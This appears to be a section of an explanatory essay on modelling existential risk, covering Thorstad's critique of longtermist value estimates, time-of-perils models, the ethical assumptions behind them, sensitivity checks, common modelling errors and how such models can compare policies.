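Mathers's forum post *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (2025) asked whether any leading organisation or advocate had properly answered these arguments. Mathers knew only of discussion in forum comments, and suspected that Thorstad had looked harder for errors that make estimates of the future population too high than for errors that make them too low.

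*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that nobody should be very confident either way about whether humanity will last a billion years. Anyone who assumes a constant risk of 20% per century is absurdly confident that it won't, because that risk implies less than a one in 10^900,000 chance of lasting that long. The essay concludes that the case for protecting the long-run future does not have to rest on tiny probabilities.

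This is a good objection to treating 20% as a known constant, but uncertainty about the constant doesn't make acting more valuable. Thorstad's result is that acting is worth *fv* whatever the constant risk is, so the average over any set of possible constant risks is also *fv*. Including worlds where the risk is very low lengthens humanity's expected future, but an action this century would rarely save anyone in those worlds. For the action to be much more valuable, the possibilities must include worlds that are dangerous now and safe later.

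Even a small chance of such a world changes the result. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, and a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% for ever. The 10% cut is then worth about 1.7*v*, or 17 times its value if the risk were certain to stay constant. Almost all of that value comes from the 1% chance. Thorstad's doubts about why the danger would end therefore have to be very strong to bring the value close to 0.1*v*.

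An unlikely scenario can dominate the average value of reducing risk even when its value is finite. In Muñoz Morán's results for a one-year effect, the action is about 100 million times as valuable in a time of perils with cubic growth as it is with constant risk and constant value. Even at odds of one in a million, the first scenario would contribute about 100 times as much as the second. Rethink Priorities suggests that a minuscule chance of one scenario will not overshadow the rest, but this does not follow from the value being finite in all 20 of its scenarios.

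Thorstad's conclusion also allows that reducing risk can be valuable. At a constant 20% risk, a 10% cut is worth ten years of everything good in the world. Thorstad accepts that some projects may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today, and that the world may well spend too little on reducing risk. He disputes the claim that such work is astronomically better than, say, fighting poverty.

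### Which conclusions depend on ethics

Thorstad grants his opponents a *totalist* ethics, in which the value of a future is the total wellbeing of everyone who lives in it. He also lets them maximise expected value, however small the probabilities. Someone who rejects either assumption should use the results differently.

The large values in Thorstad's table come almost entirely from lives that have not begun. A person who thinks that creating happy people is neither good nor bad would ignore those lives, but could still want to protect people alive now. Cutting a 20% risk of extinction by a tenth lowers everyone's chance of dying in the catastrophe by two percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that would save 160 million in expectation, if the catastrophe came during their lifetimes. That estimate does not depend on the post-peril risk or on how long the perils last.

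Counting only present people also reverses Thorstad's result about pessimism, because cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is then ten times as good as cutting a 2% risk by a tenth. The two are equally good only if future lives count, because the shorter future under the higher risk then offsets the larger number of people saved.

Even for a totalist, the benefit depends on how good the future would be. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that someone can be sure survival is good and still not know how much weight to give it against other priorities. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that the future is probably good on balance, since powerful future agents are unlikely to seek exactly what people today think is bad. They give little weight to the idea that survivors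 could always choose to stop if things went badly, because the worst futures would mostly be run by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not make that choice.

Other people value humanity's survival for its own sake. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues, in a passage Fanciullo discusses, that there are reasons to prevent extinction besides the good lives future people would lead. On such a view, equally happy aliens would not fully make up for the loss of humanity, so the discount for replacement should be smaller than 75%. The case for flourishing depends less on totalism, since someone who does not mind whether future people exist may still care how well they live if they do.

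Only some of these calculations depend on very small probabilities. A worldwide programme that cut this century's risk from 20% to 18% would have a one in 50 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the period of high risk were known to last two centuries, a civilisation saved by the programme would have an 80% chance of reaching safety. People buy insurance against events that are no more likely than this. A single donor's chance of making the difference is far smaller, perhaps one in billions. Someone unwilling to give money at such odds could support the programme as a voter while donating to a health charity.

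## Checking how far the answer depends on the model

In Thorstad's examples, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth anything from 0.1*v* to 160*v*, depending mainly on whether the danger ends and how soon. So even after filling in every number in a model, a modeller still needs to know how much of the answer comes from its structure, meaning the choice of states and how the risk changes over time.

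### Three structures for one question

In 2026, Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the chance that civilisation will collapse beyond recovery within 1,000 years, using three kinds of model:

- a time of perils
- a continuous-time Markov chain with several competing dangers
- a causal model, in which the hazard rate depends on how capabilities and governance develop

Sepulveda-Jimenez first assumed that the rates tend to be high or low together, so a world with one severe danger probably has others. Only the natural extinction rate has direct evidence, which comes from humanity's survival record. Sepulveda-Jimenez then adjusted the rates to fit forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

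The median chance of collapse ranged from about 1% to about 49% across the models. This gap was wider than the uncertainty left within each model, and Sepulveda-Jimenez attributes almost all of the gap to differences in model structure. On this view, any single figure for risk over such a long period mostly reflects the choice of structure.

The comparison may overstate the effect. The 1% figure is for a case labelled "post-alignment", which presumably assumes that people have already aligned AI. If so, part of the gap comes from leaving out a major danger rather than from a different view of how risk changes over time.

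### Why the forecasts could not settle it

The tournament's forecasts end in 2100, less than a tenth of the way through the 1,000 years, so very different model structures can match them equally well. Each row of the next table fits the experts' median forecast of a 6% chance of extinction by 2100.

| What happens to the risk | Chance of extinction within 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| Drops to 0.01% per century in 2100 | 6% |
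| Halves every century | 14% |
| Stays constant, but humanity has a 25% chance per century of becoming completely safe | 22% |
| Stays constant for everyone | 55% |
| Doubles every century | Over 99.9% |

Forecasts for earlier dates would help very little in judging whether the risk is falling or rising. By 2050, the chance of extinction would be 2.6% if the risk halves every century and 1.8% if it doubles. That difference is much smaller than the disagreement between forecasters, since the superforecasters' median for 2100 was 1%.

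The tournament did ask about one way the period of high risk could end. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk (2023)* uses its forecasts in a model where the time of perils can end through a dramatic transformation of the economy, most likely caused by AI. Superforecasters gave such a transformation a 2.75% chance, while AI experts gave it 25%. Depending on which group they used, a modeller could therefore get exit rates that differ about ninefold, and would still have no forecast of the risk after the transformation.

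The forecasts also estimate the chance of extinction rather than of unrecoverable collapse, which could leave survivors. Sepulveda-Jimenez included a parameter, κ, to connect the two, but fitting barely changed its assumed value, so the forecasts provided almost no information about it. If half of all unrecoverable collapses end in extinction, a 6% chance of extinction implies a 12% chance of collapse. If only a fifth do, it implies 30%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes a further outcome that extinction forecasts don't measure, permanent disempowerment, in which people might stay alive and even prosper but never regain control of civilisation's future.

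More data can settle some disagreements about risk. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* gives the example of asteroids, where observations accumulate even in years without an impact, until people who started with different estimates reach nearly the same one. Nobody can collect comparable data on an unprecedented catastrophe, so people who start with different models of the problem may still assign it different probabilities after seeing the same evidence.

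### Changing the structure

A modeller should build several versions of the model that give the same risk for this century but different risks afterwards. The danger might last forever in one version, end on a fixed date in another, and have some chance of ending at any time in a third. The choice of structure hardly matters if the results are similar, but if they differ widely, the modeller should report all of them, because an average would hide the disagreement.

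The answer also depends on how the parts of a model are connected. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's survival stories work like layers of protection, since AI destroys humanity only if they all fail. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that the relationships between the layers make disaster more likely than it first appears to someone with no idea whether each layer will hold. Such effects can be large. Four layers that each have a 50% chance of failing will all fail about 6% of the time if they are independent, but 50% of the time if a single cause, such as an arms race, decides whether they all hold or all fail.

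### Running the model backwards

The next check is to apply the model to the past. If the running example's extinction risk of 15% per century had applied throughout humanity's 2,000 centuries, the chance of surviving this long would be about 1 in 10^141. The model must therefore include a date when the danger began. If it began in 1945, the chance of surviving until 2026 is 88%, which is consistent with humanity's survival so far.

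Passing this test is weak evidence, because nobody would be alive to see a failure. Events that leave survivors provide a better test. Suppose a model includes a 0.5% chance per year that nuclear war ends civilisation, and its author believes that one nuclear war in ten would do so. The chance of a nuclear war must then be 5% per year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years since the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb would be only 2%, so either one of the author's numbers is wrong or the world has been very lucky.

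Forecasts of related events allow a similar check. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* points out, someone who gives a 5% chance each to a major pandemic and to extinction from a pandemic must believe that every major pandemic would kill everyone. The tournament experts' medians of 20% for a catastrophe and 6% for extinction imply that roughly 30% of catastrophes would end in extinction. The superforecasters' medians imply about 11%.

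The past is also a useful benchmark for the post-peril risk. The survival record of prehistoric humans suggests that their extinction risk was probably no higher than one in 870 per century. If so, a post-peril risk of 1% per century would make a "secure" civilisation at least 8.7 times as likely to die out in a given century as prehistoric humans were.

### Looking a million years ahead

A post-peril risk of 0.1% per century is hard for most people to interpret, so the modeller can use it to calculate the chance that humanity lasts a million years. In the running example, where 62.5% of civilisations reach security, that chance is about 1 in 35,000. It rises to 23% if the post-peril risk is 0.01% per century, and to 62% if the risk is one in a million per century.

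The calculation also works in reverse. Someone who gives humanity a 5% chance of lasting a million years could set the post-peril risk at about 0.025% per century. Or they could suppose that 8% of the civilisations that reach security face almost no further risk, while the rest soon die out. Both versions fit the 5% estimate, but the chance of lasting ten million years is about 1 in 150 billion in the first and still about 5% in the second. Checking the chance of survival at a second distant date can therefore distinguish assumptions that give the same result at the first.

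### Finding the input that matters most

The next table varies the inputs of the running example one at a time. The starting values are a 15% extinction risk, a 25% exit rate to security, a 20% chance that the oppressive order breaks down, and a 0.1% post-peril risk, all per century. They give a 62.5% chance of reaching security and 625 expected secure centuries.

| Input, per century | Range tested | Chance of reaching security | Expected secure centuries |
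|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk during the perils | 20% to 1.3% | 56% to 95% | 556 to 951 |
| Exit rate to security | 5% to 50% | 25% to 77% | 250 to 769 |
| Chance that oppression breaks down | 0% to 20% | 56% to 62.5% | 556 to 625 |
| Post-peril risk | 1% to one in a million | 62.5% throughout | 63 to 625,000 |

The exit rate has the largest effect on the chance of reaching security, while the post-peril risk has by far the largest effect on how long security lasts. A modeller who ranks the inputs should therefore say which result the ranking is for.

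The ranking of inputs also depends on the range over which each one is varied. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years at between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in 10. Varying such an estimate by only a fifth in each direction would make the input look unimportant.

Changing one input at a time also misses how inputs interact. Doubling the exit rate to 50% adds 144 secure centuries if the post-peril risk is 0.1%, but 144,000 if that risk is one in a million. The most important input can also change with the starting point, as it did in Blanco and colleagues' simulation, so the test is worth repeating from both an optimistic and a pessimistic starting point.

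### Common errors and their signs

Some mistakes leave a recognisable pattern in the results.

| Error | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing annual and per-century rates | Expected durations are wrong by a factor of about 100 | At a risk of 0.01%, security lasts a million years on average if the rate is per century, but 10,000 years if it is per year |
| Counting the same AI risk as both a one-off and a continuing hazard | This century's total risk is higher than the estimate used to set it | Ord's one in six already includes AI, and adding a separate 10% raises it to 25% |
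| Making security certain by definition | The chance of lasting a million years equals the chance of reaching security | Both are 62.5% in the running example with no post-peril risk, but a risk of 0.1% cuts the first to 1 in 35,000 |
| Averaging rates before calculating durations | Calculating the duration at each rate first gives a much longer average | With equal chances of 1% and 0.01% per century, the result is 198 centuries instead of 5,050 |
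| Setting the exit rate and later risk independently when AI drives both | A change of view about AI alters only one of them | Expected secure centuries are about 2,950 instead of 3,870 |

The units are easy to confuse because Thorstad's 0.01% is per century, while Rethink Priorities' default of 0.01% is per year.

The example in the last row assumes an even chance that AI can enforce safety rules reliably. If it can, the exit rate is 50% per century and the later risk is 0.01%. If it cannot, the exit rate is 10% and the later risk is 1%. The extinction risk during the perils stays at 15%, so humanity can expect about 7,690 secure centuries in the first case and 40 in the second, an average of about 3,870. Treating the two inputs as independent adds impossible combinations, such as AI bringing about a quick exit but then providing little protection. As with an uncertain hazard rate, the remedy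 is to run the model once for each possibility and average the results.

### Uses for a model with unreliable totals

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* reviews 67 estimates, covering 13 kinds of hazard, and concludes that no single method of quantifying existential risk is best, though some suit certain purposes better than others. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends using models to estimate the value of policies and to help people on different sides of the argument communicate, neither of which requires an accurate estimate of total risk.

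Suppose a government can either cut this century's extinction risk from 15% to 13.5% or raise the chance of reaching security this century from 25% to 26%. In the running example, a civilisation still in danger next century has a 62.5% chance of eventually becoming secure. The first policy saves 1.5% of civilisations, so it raises the overall chance of security by 0.94 percentage points. The second moves 1% of civilisations from danger to security, which is worth 0.375 points because most of them would have become secure anyway. The first policy is therefore 2.5 times as good, whether the post-peril risk is 1% or one in a million.

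Changing the model's structure can still reverse this ranking. If AGI arrives this century and offers humanity's only chance of security, the first policy doesn't raise the chance of security, because the civilisations it saves can never become secure, while the second raises it by one percentage point. The two policies are equally good if a civilisation still in danger next century has a 40% chance of eventually reaching security. People who disagree about the policies can therefore focus on whether that chance is above or below 40%.

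Comparing either policy with a health charity is much harder, because it requires estimating the total value of a secure future. The first policy adds about one secure century if the post-peril risk is 1%, and more than 9,000 if that risk is one in a million.

A model can also show which disagreements matter. One commenter on Thorstad's forum post thought that arguing a particular parameter should not be constant was much better than arguing in the abstract. Thorstad agreed and encouraged the commenter to write down a rival model.

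Two people who disagree can find out why by filling in the same model and exchanging one input at a time. Suppose one uses the running example's 15% extinction risk and 25% exit rate, which give a 62.5% chance of security. The other uses 7.6% and 5%, and gets 40%. If the first person adopts the second's extinction risk, their answer rises to 77%, further from the second person's. If they adopt only the exit rate, it falls to 25%. The second person is more pessimistic overall because of the exit rate, despite expecting a lower extinction risk each century, so they should discuss the exit rate. If their answers still differ after they exchange every number, their models have different structures.
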